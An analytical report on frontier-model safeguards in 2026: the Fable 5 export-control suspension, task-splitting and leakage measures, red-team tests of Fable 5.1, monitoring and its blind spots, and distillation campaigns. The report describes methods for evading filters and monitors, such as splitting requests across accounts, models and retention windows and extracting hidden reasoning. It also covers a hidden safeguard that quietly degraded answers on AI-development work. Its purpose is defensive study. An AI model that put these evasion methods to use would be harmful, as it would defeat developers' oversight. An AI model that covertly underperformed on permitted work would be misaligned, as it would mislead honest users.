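At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to make a company apply for export licences immediately, without public rulemaking. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

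In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He found the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because the law does not clearly treat remote use of a model as an export. A ban on all foreign access would depend on the claim that Fable 5's filters were inadequate, but the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

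The government was concerned because, given how Anthropic had built the two versions, a serious hole in Fable 5's filter would give the public what Anthropic had meant to keep for vetted partners. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the White House's work on AI, made this case in a post that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. According to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

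Officials also had reasons to act quickly. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report in which a person familiar with the matter said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, part of the government's concern was unrelated to how Fable 5's filter handled reworded requests.

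The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the letter. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark quoted by Bracy, that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem.

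They also disagreed about what the bypass could do. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak "was very serious", but that the details were classified (*The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*). If the officials were right, *H* was large and a rapid suspension was easier to justify. Moussouris's description of the report does not support a claim that strong, and outsiders cannot examine the classified material.

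S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who oversees export controls, later defended the administration's decision before Congress. Kessler said the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said CAISI was the office responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the directive, and said the law did not require them to.

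### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could also identify them. These included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On this evidence, *H* was close to zero for everything in the report.

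This is good evidence about the report, but weaker evidence about what the rewording could have achieved elsewhere. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the flaws in the demonstration that Anthropic had seen were minor and relatively simple. A test on easy flaws cannot show whether the same kind of request would have led Fable 5 to difficult flaws that other models miss.

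The CyberGym results suggest that the average difference would have been modest, but there could still be a few important flaws that only the stronger model would find.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing that Fable 5 had done what a defender needs when it found a fault, repaired it and tested the repair. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, though she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her. She also said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

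Other security professionals agreed with her. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding company Corridor, told The Atlantic that the jailbreak did not appear to have produced the abilities Mythos was known for. Nearly 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore useful as a judgement of what current models can do and what defenders need, but not as an independent check of Amazon's findings.

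### The new classifier and the return of the models

Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The company also began working with Amazon and other partners to draft its severity scale for jailbreaks.

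Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A judgement from government testers carries some weight, but this one was relayed by the company under examination, without figures. It also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past. Presumably CAISI was judging how well the filter resisted attacks in general, and a filter can do that well and still let through one ordinary description of the work.

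On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means that goods reach people who are not meant to have them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

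Moussouris's prediction was too strong if she meant that no classifier could stop the reported technique. Her point about the drawback was sounder, because the new classifier has no more information about a user's purpose than the old one had. When it blocks attackers, it also blocks honest users who make similar requests. Anthropic acknowledged the extra false positives but did not say how many there would be, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the benefit of the repair.

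The benefit may also have been small. The fallback, Opus 4.8, was one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, so a user who repeated Amazon's experiment might have got similar help from it. The new classifier reduces the danger only where Fable 5 would have found something Opus 4.8 could not. As Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, Amazon's report contained no such case.

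The 99% figure applies to one technique. While the models were still offline, Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic could probably block the reported bypass within days, but that no developer could promise there would never be another. Honest programmers have many ways of describing work that involves finding faults. If the developer blocks another description after each new report, the filter covers more and more of ordinary programming.

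Retraining can undo some of this damage. But the revision of the biology filter mainly helped people whose requests differ clearly from dangerous ones, and a programmer's request to fix a security flaw can match an attacker's request word for word.

The policy change for Fable 5.1 addressed part of the problem, because users no longer had to describe a search for flaws in source code as a repair.

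## Decomposition: acceptable parts, harmful whole

Decomposition means splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look acceptable, then combining the answers. A reworded request still returns the dangerous result in one exchange, where the filter could detect it, but a decomposed task may never return that result in any single exchange. The developer's policy may allow every answer, so the user can end up with something the policy forbids even though the filter made no errors.

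Suppose a model must keep a four-digit code secret. It refuses to give the code but will name a single digit, because one digit still leaves 1,000 possible codes. A user who asks for each digit in turn has the code after four requests, although no single reply contained it. A filter that rereads the whole conversation each time would probably catch this by the third request. But if the user sends each request from a different account, each conversation the filter checks contains only one harmless question.

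Real tasks are harder to split than a code. The user has to work out which parts the task needs and then fit the answers together. A second model can help with both, and an attacker can run a weaker model without safeguards on their own computer.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. His questions to ChatGPT included how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. A search engine could probably have answered those two questions too, so the case is better evidence of what such misuse looks like than of how much the model helped.

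### Measuring what the answers reveal together

A test that checked replies one at a time would find nothing wrong in the example of the code. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much the asker learns about a forbidden answer from all the replies together. They call this quantity impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p(a\* | h, q) × log [ p(a\* | h, q) / p(a\* | q) ]

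Here q is the forbidden question, a\* is its correct answer, and h is everything the asker has collected from the model. The asker gives the correct answer a probability of p(a\* | q) beforehand and p(a\* | h, q) afterwards. The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems to the asker. The factor in front of it shrinks the result if the asker is still unsure. Without that factor, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, though only the second leaves the asker with an answer worth acting on.

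Someone who knows nothing about the code gives the right one a probability of 1 in 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, the leakage grows as follows:

| Digits learned | Probability given to the right code | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

If the user spreads the requests over four accounts, a developer who looks at each account separately finds a leakage of 0.001 per account, or 0.004 in total. The person who controls the accounts has the whole code, so the true leakage is 4, a thousand times as much.

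To guarantee safety by this measure, a developer would have to cap the expected leakage for any asker and any set of questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a safeguard limits each single answer to a leakage of ε, then *k* answers from separate conversations leak at most

*k* × ε + D

where D allows for dependence between the answers. D is zero for the code, because every reply follows from one fixed fact. The limit ε has to hold for the asker to whom an answer is worth the most. Among people who know some of the digits and have no idea of the others, that is someone with three digits already. The fourth raises their probability from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of 1, and four answers at 1 each give the total of 4. Since the developer can't see what an asker has learned elsewhere, it has to treat every digit as if it were the last one missing.

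A guarantee of this kind makes the model less useful. One safeguard the researchers analyse returns the real answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the largest leakage any answer could cause. To keep the total leakage from four requests for digits below 0.4, ε and *t* would both have to be 0.1. The model would then withhold nine answers out of ten from everyone who asked, and its expected usefulness on those questions would fall to a tenth.

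The researchers also prove that any safeguard with such a cap limits what honest users can learn. These users can still learn a lot if they want different knowledge from what the attacker wants, or if the answers would lead an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A programmer therefore loses a lot of useful information when an intruder wants to understand the same flaw.

No developer could calculate these quantities for a public model, because that would take a full list of forbidden answers and an estimate of what every user already knows. The measure is more practical in a test where a small model acts as the attacker. Researchers can directly observe the probability the small model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question, before and after it consults a larger, guarded model.

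Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting on questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that an automatic filter had classed as unsafe. With the small open model Mistral-7B as the attacker, measured leakage on the biology questions averaged 0.95 with splitting, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreak method. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry, the advantage was smaller and, with this attacker, not statistically significant.

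The result shows that splitting questions can get knowledge past a filter, but real attackers may not have needed to split these ones. Brown and colleagues found that two safety-trained Claude models, when asked directly, answered more than 99.9% of the collection the questions came from.

### The test of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs, a company that had already tested Fable 5 for Anthropic, tried to bypass Fable 5.1's safeguards before the model's release in September 2026. Anthropic reports that the testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce, in an isolated environment, an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers did not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task, and they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that would unblock most or all of a forbidden class of tasks.

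The testers reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. In one, Fable 5.1 found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other 10, the testers split the task into requests for defensive or educational material, which the policy also allows. None of these requests revealed the target or the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model. In three of them, the second model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which concerned Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components as separate programming tasks in fresh conversations and, when the testers asked, ran the script that combined them. The second model wrote the component that aimed the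 attack at the target.

The Log4Shell session is the closest of the four to an ordinary filter failure, because Fable 5.1 wrote parts of the program and also ran the combined program. All four sessions required a lot of manual work from the testers, and each approach was specific to its task.

According to Anthropic, the filter made no mistakes in these sessions, because the policy allows what Fable 5.1 wrote. But the testers used Fable 5.1 in developing four exploits that the policy forbids. How serious this is depends on what the second model could have done without Fable 5.1.

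### Could the weaker model have done it alone?

Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided. This is plausible because the flaws were public, and in every successful session the second model supplied the steps that turned the material into a weapon. Weaker models can also do this kind of work. In Anthropic's Firefox test of the models' underlying ability, Opus 5 built a full working exploit in 131 of 250 trials, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1.

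However, Anthropic reports no run in which the second model tried the four tasks alone. The second model may have needed Fable 5.1's material, or the testers may have used Fable 5.1 only because they had been hired to test it. Anthropic also does not name the second model. The Opus 5 score is a poor substitute for a direct trial because it measures what that model can do, not what its safeguards would let an attacker do.

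A control experiment could settle the question. Testers would get the same tasks and number of hours, with the second model but without Fable 5.1. In one condition, they would give the second model the whole task. In another, they would split the task as before but have the second model also answer the parts, so that only the source of the answers changed. The uplift would be the difference in success between these runs and the runs with Fable 5.1.

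The organisers would have to assign tasks to testers at random, because someone who has already built an exploit will be faster the second time. Some of the flaws should be too recent to appear in any model's training data. The tasks should also be hard enough that the second model often fails, since otherwise Fable 5.1 could not raise the success rate much. Four successes are too few for a reliable comparison. The testers should also record their time, because Fable 5.1 could save an attacker days without changing the final result.

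Brown and colleagues carried out an experiment of this kind on written questions. They define uplift as

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r(weak) is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. The researchers had a language model write questions about dangerous biology and kept only the 50, about 1%, that met three conditions. Weak models mostly got them wrong, safety-trained models refused them, and several strong models that were willing to answer all gave the same answer.

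A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then split each question, sent the parts to a strong model and wrote a final answer. It could send up to 12 requests per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for four of the seven strong models, with the best of four jailbreak methods for comparison.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
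| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting had its largest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which refused nearly all direct requests and also resisted the jailbreaks. It had no advantage with models that were easy to jailbreak.

The small model alone did about as well as guessing. When it split the questions and also answered the parts itself, it got 28% to 33% right, so most of the gain must have come from the strong model's answers. The report on Fable 5.1 lacks this comparison.

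The gain was smaller for Qwen3-235B, a better and much larger open model. It answered 73% of the questions alone, 73% with GPT-5's help and 85% with Gemini 2.5's. Anthropic's expectation could therefore be right for one weaker model and wrong for another. A fair control would use the best model without safeguards that an attacker can get.

These figures probably overstate the uplift for the small model. The researchers chose questions that it got wrong, which lowers its score when it works alone. They also counted an answer as correct if the strong models agreed on it, without asking an expert. On 15 further questions about cybersecurity, the uplift was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them. Choosing the right option is also much easier than building a working exploit.

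### Linking requests to each other

The simplest defence is to judge the whole conversation instead of only the latest message, as Fable's classifiers already do. This would catch someone who asks for all four digits in one conversation, but not someone who starts a new conversation for each digit. To catch the second person, the developer has to store requests and link them to the same user, or to several accounts that seem to belong together.

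Anthropic says it keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. The rule took effect with the launch of Fable 5 and mainly affected businesses whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would store nothing, because it already kept consumer conversations. Automated systems search the stored traffic. Anthropic's staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

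Monitoring accounts has worked in at least one real case. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic in November 2025 described an espionage campaign in which the attackers had split intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible. Anthropic responded in part by identifying and banning the accounts involved. The case doesn't show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

Brown and colleagues also measured how well monitors detect split tasks. They first tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open filter model, on single requests. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for jailbreak prompts and only 0.60 for the parts of split questions. Training the filter on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

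They then tried to detect harmful users. If a monitor reads only a user's latest 30 or so requests, an attacker can push the revealing ones out of view by sending many harmless requests in between. The researchers' design instead scores every request and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's whole history. A language model then judges these together.

The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When one request in 100 was harmful and the detectors had to catch 90% of cases, 13% of the new monitor's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for a filter that judged each request separately.

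This is a large improvement, but it isn't enough to justify automatic punishment. An AUROC of 0.86 means that, on average, 14% of honest users look more suspicious than a given attacker. With 100,000 honest users like those in the test, reviewers who started with the most suspicious accounts would check an average of 14,000 honest users before reaching that attacker. Ordinary traffic should be easier to sort, because the honest users in the test were asking about subjects close to the forbidden ones. A developer could reasonably use the monitor to choose accounts for closer review.

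### Monitoring without keeping the data

Many business customers objected to the 30-day rule, especially banks, hospitals and law firms that are not allowed to leave confidential material with a supplier. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The developers then looked for ways to monitor requests over time without holding the data themselves.

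In August 2026, OpenAI previewed its answer to this problem, a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns across related requests (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and uses this to decide whether to act. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

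Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the stored traffic in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of it for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

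This works well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to stop them too. If the organisation itself is misusing the model, the flag goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI gets its own signal. Neither company gave a detection rate when it announced its system, so outsiders can't tell how either system compares with the monitor that Brown and colleagues tested.

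The change has left a temporary gap in monitoring. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but eligible organisations can use all three without retention until the new system is ready. Filters still check each of their requests, but Anthropic cannot search for patterns in traffic that nobody stores, so a patient attacker with a stolen login to one of these organisations would be harder to find.

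### What one developer cannot see

Even a good monitor depends on linking related requests. An attacker with several accounts can give each one a short, ordinary history. Brown and colleagues point out that this has drawbacks for the attacker, because each account may need its own payment details or identity check, and switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest that developers make throwaway accounts harder to open. But accounts may be harder to link if each customer's traffic is stored separately.

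An attacker can also split the parts among several companies' models. Each developer would have only part of the record, and none could reconstruct the task without exchanging data that customers have paid to keep private. If one of the models runs on the attacker's own computer, no company has a record of that part. In the Trajectory Labs test, the second model supplied the most incriminating steps, so an attacker who ran such a model locally would leave only defensive and educational requests on Anthropic's servers.

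Even with a complete record of a user's requests, a monitor might not be able to identify an attacker. Someone who maintains a program also asks for repairs, tests and explanations of flaws, often over several weeks and in many separate conversations. If an attacker's history looks the same, the monitor cannot tell the two apart any better than a filter that reads a single request.

The attacker also benefits from waiting. Someone who asks for one digit of the code every 31 days never has two requests in the same 30-day window. Anthropic deletes its copy of the old traffic unless a flag or a legal duty requires it to keep it, while the attacker keeps every answer and can combine them later or use them to train another model.

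## Extraction: learning from permitted answers

Extraction means copying an ability from a guarded model into one that the guarded model's developer does not control. The attacker can then use the ability without sending the guarded model another request, so the developer's filters and bans can no longer stop them.

The usual method is distillation, in which the attacker trains a weaker model on the guarded model's answers. Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and other US developers object when another company distils their models without permission, usually through accounts opened under false names.

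Some attackers also want the model's hidden reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary of these steps. The full text is valuable for training because the weaker model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

Theft of the weights is a different problem, because a thief who copies them has the whole model and doesn't need its answers. Only computer security can prevent it. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A leak of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, reveals some text but doesn't give anyone the model's abilities, and Anthropic does not count such leaks as a cyber risk.

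### Why each request looks ordinary

Someone who wants to teach a weaker model to program asks a stronger one to write programs, as millions of honest customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are suspicious. A filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect this volume, repetition or coordination.

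Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that harmless answers from a guarded model can help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. The answers collected in such a distillation campaign may contain nothing forbidden even when read together, whereas the answers to a forbidden task that an attacker has split up do reveal something forbidden when combined. Anthropic gave no figures for how much such harmless answers help. If they help a lot, a filter that blocks dangerous subjects perfectly would still let some of the dangerous ability out, and the copy would have none of the original's safeguards.

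Counting each account's requests does not solve the problem either, because attackers spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic's disclosures give enough figures to work out averages for four campaigns by Chinese companies:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
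| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |

A programmer who uses Claude all day could easily send more than 26 requests. Accounts varied around these averages, and some probably lasted only a few days before Anthropic closed them. Still, a limit low enough to catch most of these accounts would also catch many ordinary customers.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

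In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies wanted to distill Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers.

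Anthropic found the campaigns mainly through information about the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Request metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

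Google also reported in February that companies and researchers around the world had tried to copy Gemini's abilities. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to expose and replicate Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had countered them automatically.

On 10 June, Anthropic sent two US senators a letter accusing people linked to Alibaba of running the campaign in the first row of the table, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. OpenAI raised similar concerns about its own systems. By July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together to detect such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reported.

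Anthropic's September report names seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and kept some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services people used to access Claude.

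SenseTime's method is especially hard to detect from the requests, because ordinary users wrote them for ordinary purposes and the buyer never had to query Claude to get the data. Even judging each user's intentions perfectly would not have revealed the distillation.

### What remains inference

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check the attributions because it has not published the underlying account records. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. This gives the attributions some support, but the support is only partly independent because Anthropic shares technical evidence with the authorities.

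The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a company obtained. Zhipu used some of its requests to have Claude clean up reasoning the company had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own models. A forwarded request from a Moonshot customer counts towards the total whether or not Moonshot trained on the answer.

It is even harder to tell how much the answers improved the resulting models. On 22 July, a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). The three agencies repeated this in September and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. But when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days, because Anthropic had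 withdrawn it for most of June. So data from Fable could have helped with the last stages of training, but probably not with most of it. Anthropic's own report counts only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

US and UK government testers found K3's hacking abilities significantly weaker than those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable's cyber filter may have kept those abilities out of the copied answers, or Moonshot may never have sought them. The agencies list software engineering and mathematics among Moonshot's targets, but not hacking.

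None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the same newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic also named SenseTime.

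China's Ministry of Commerce has responded more directly. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that these companies used false accounts and stolen payment details.

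### How Anthropic protects Fable

When Fable 5 launched, its distillation classifier sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, as the cyber and biology filters did (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). This fallback protects less against distillation than against hacking. Opus 4.8 often fails to build a working exploit, so switching to it can stop an attack. But it writes good code and explains its reasoning well, so a distiller who triggers the fallback can carry on with a somewhat weaker teacher model. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September were collecting answers mainly from Opus models.

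Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning without falling back to a weaker Claude model. It has not explained why, but the likely reason is that the weaker model's reasoning is also worth stealing. Anthropic also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek still recovered full reasoning from Opus models. With Fable 5.1, the company stopped letting new API accounts change earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could make the model reveal its reasoning.

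Testing some of Anthropic's classifiers now also costs money. Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a request that it blocks before the model has written anything. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it now charges for such requests when they are blocked by the distillation, biology or AI development classifiers, which it chose because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Honest users blocked by mistake still have to pay, and attackers with a stolen card or login may be spending someone else's money.

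The measures aimed at accounts fit the problem better. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that belong to the same reseller network and tries to trace them to one organisation before it acts, so that it can close them all at once. It can also make suspicious users verify their identity. But after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts.

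### Hidden and visible safeguards

Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, the filter on frontier AI development, from the people it affected. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said that Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development but that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

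*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, separates two objections that critics often made together: that Anthropic withheld its best abilities from AI researchers, and that it did so without telling them. The visible fallback that replaced the hidden safeguard in June addressed only the second. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

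Anthropic originally chose a hidden safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, according to its explanation reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anyone who sees a block can change the request and try again, so a visible safeguard must withstand many attempts and takes time to build. Anthropic said a hidden one could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false positives.

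One company probed Claude with more than 12,000 requests, each a different attempt to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the company could see which had worked and used those methods in a larger campaign. A hidden safeguard would have made it harder to tell which attempts had succeeded.

Secrecy gives less protection against an attacker with enough resources to check the answers. A company that collects millions of answers can compare a sample with another model's and notice that something is wrong, which a researcher with one question usually can't do. The three US agencies say that Chinese developers already use sophisticated quality tests to detect countermeasures.

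Honest users therefore bear much of the harm from a hidden safeguard. In a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.03% would be 3,000 requests, some of them from people the classifier had misjudged. These people would know if a visible fallback had given them a weaker model's answer, but with a hidden reduction they might build on bad advice or blame their own method when an experiment failed. Outside researchers testing Fable would have a similar problem, because they could not tell a limit of the model from deliberate interference.

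Secrecy also damaged trust in Anthropic's reasons for restricting the model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety serves to justify monopoly. Anthropic was right to make the safeguard visible, since honest researchers work on the subject it restricts.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a developer has evidence against a particular group of accounts. Closing the accounts shows the attacker which ones to replace, while giving them worse answers could spoil the attacker's training data before the attacker notices. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers.

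But the requests from such accounts may come from innocent people. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi when their requests went to Claude, and resellers mix distillation traffic with other users' work. If Anthropic had secretly made its answers worse, some of these people would have received faulty code or analysis without knowing that Claude had written it. A developer should therefore close the accounts rather than alter the answers, unless it is confident that only the distiller will use them.

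### Measuring the protection

Anthropic had outside testers and its own staff attack Fable 5's cyber filter before launch, but the model's system card includes no comparable test of the distillation classifier. Anthropic also has not published how many distillation attempts the classifier misses or how many honest requests it blocks.

The missing detection rate can't be calculated from the disclosed campaigns, because they include only what a developer caught. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges from three companies in February and over 151 million from Alibaba alone between May and July. Companies may have been copying more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying.

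How early a developer stops a campaign matters more than whether the developer eventually detects it. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model's programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so many of the companies had probably obtained enough useful data before Anthropic stopped them. It would help to know how many answers an attacker can collect before losing access.

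An experiment could also measure how much those answers would help an attacker. A developer would hire a team to collect answers through many accounts, once with Fable's safeguards on and once with them off, and train one copy of a weaker model on each set. It would train a third copy on answers from a model that anyone can download, to show what an attacker could gain without Fable. Comparing the three copies on ordinary and dangerous tasks would show how much ability the safeguards keep the weaker model from gaining. The developer would have to keep all three secure, since any of them might acquire dangerous abilities and have no safeguards.

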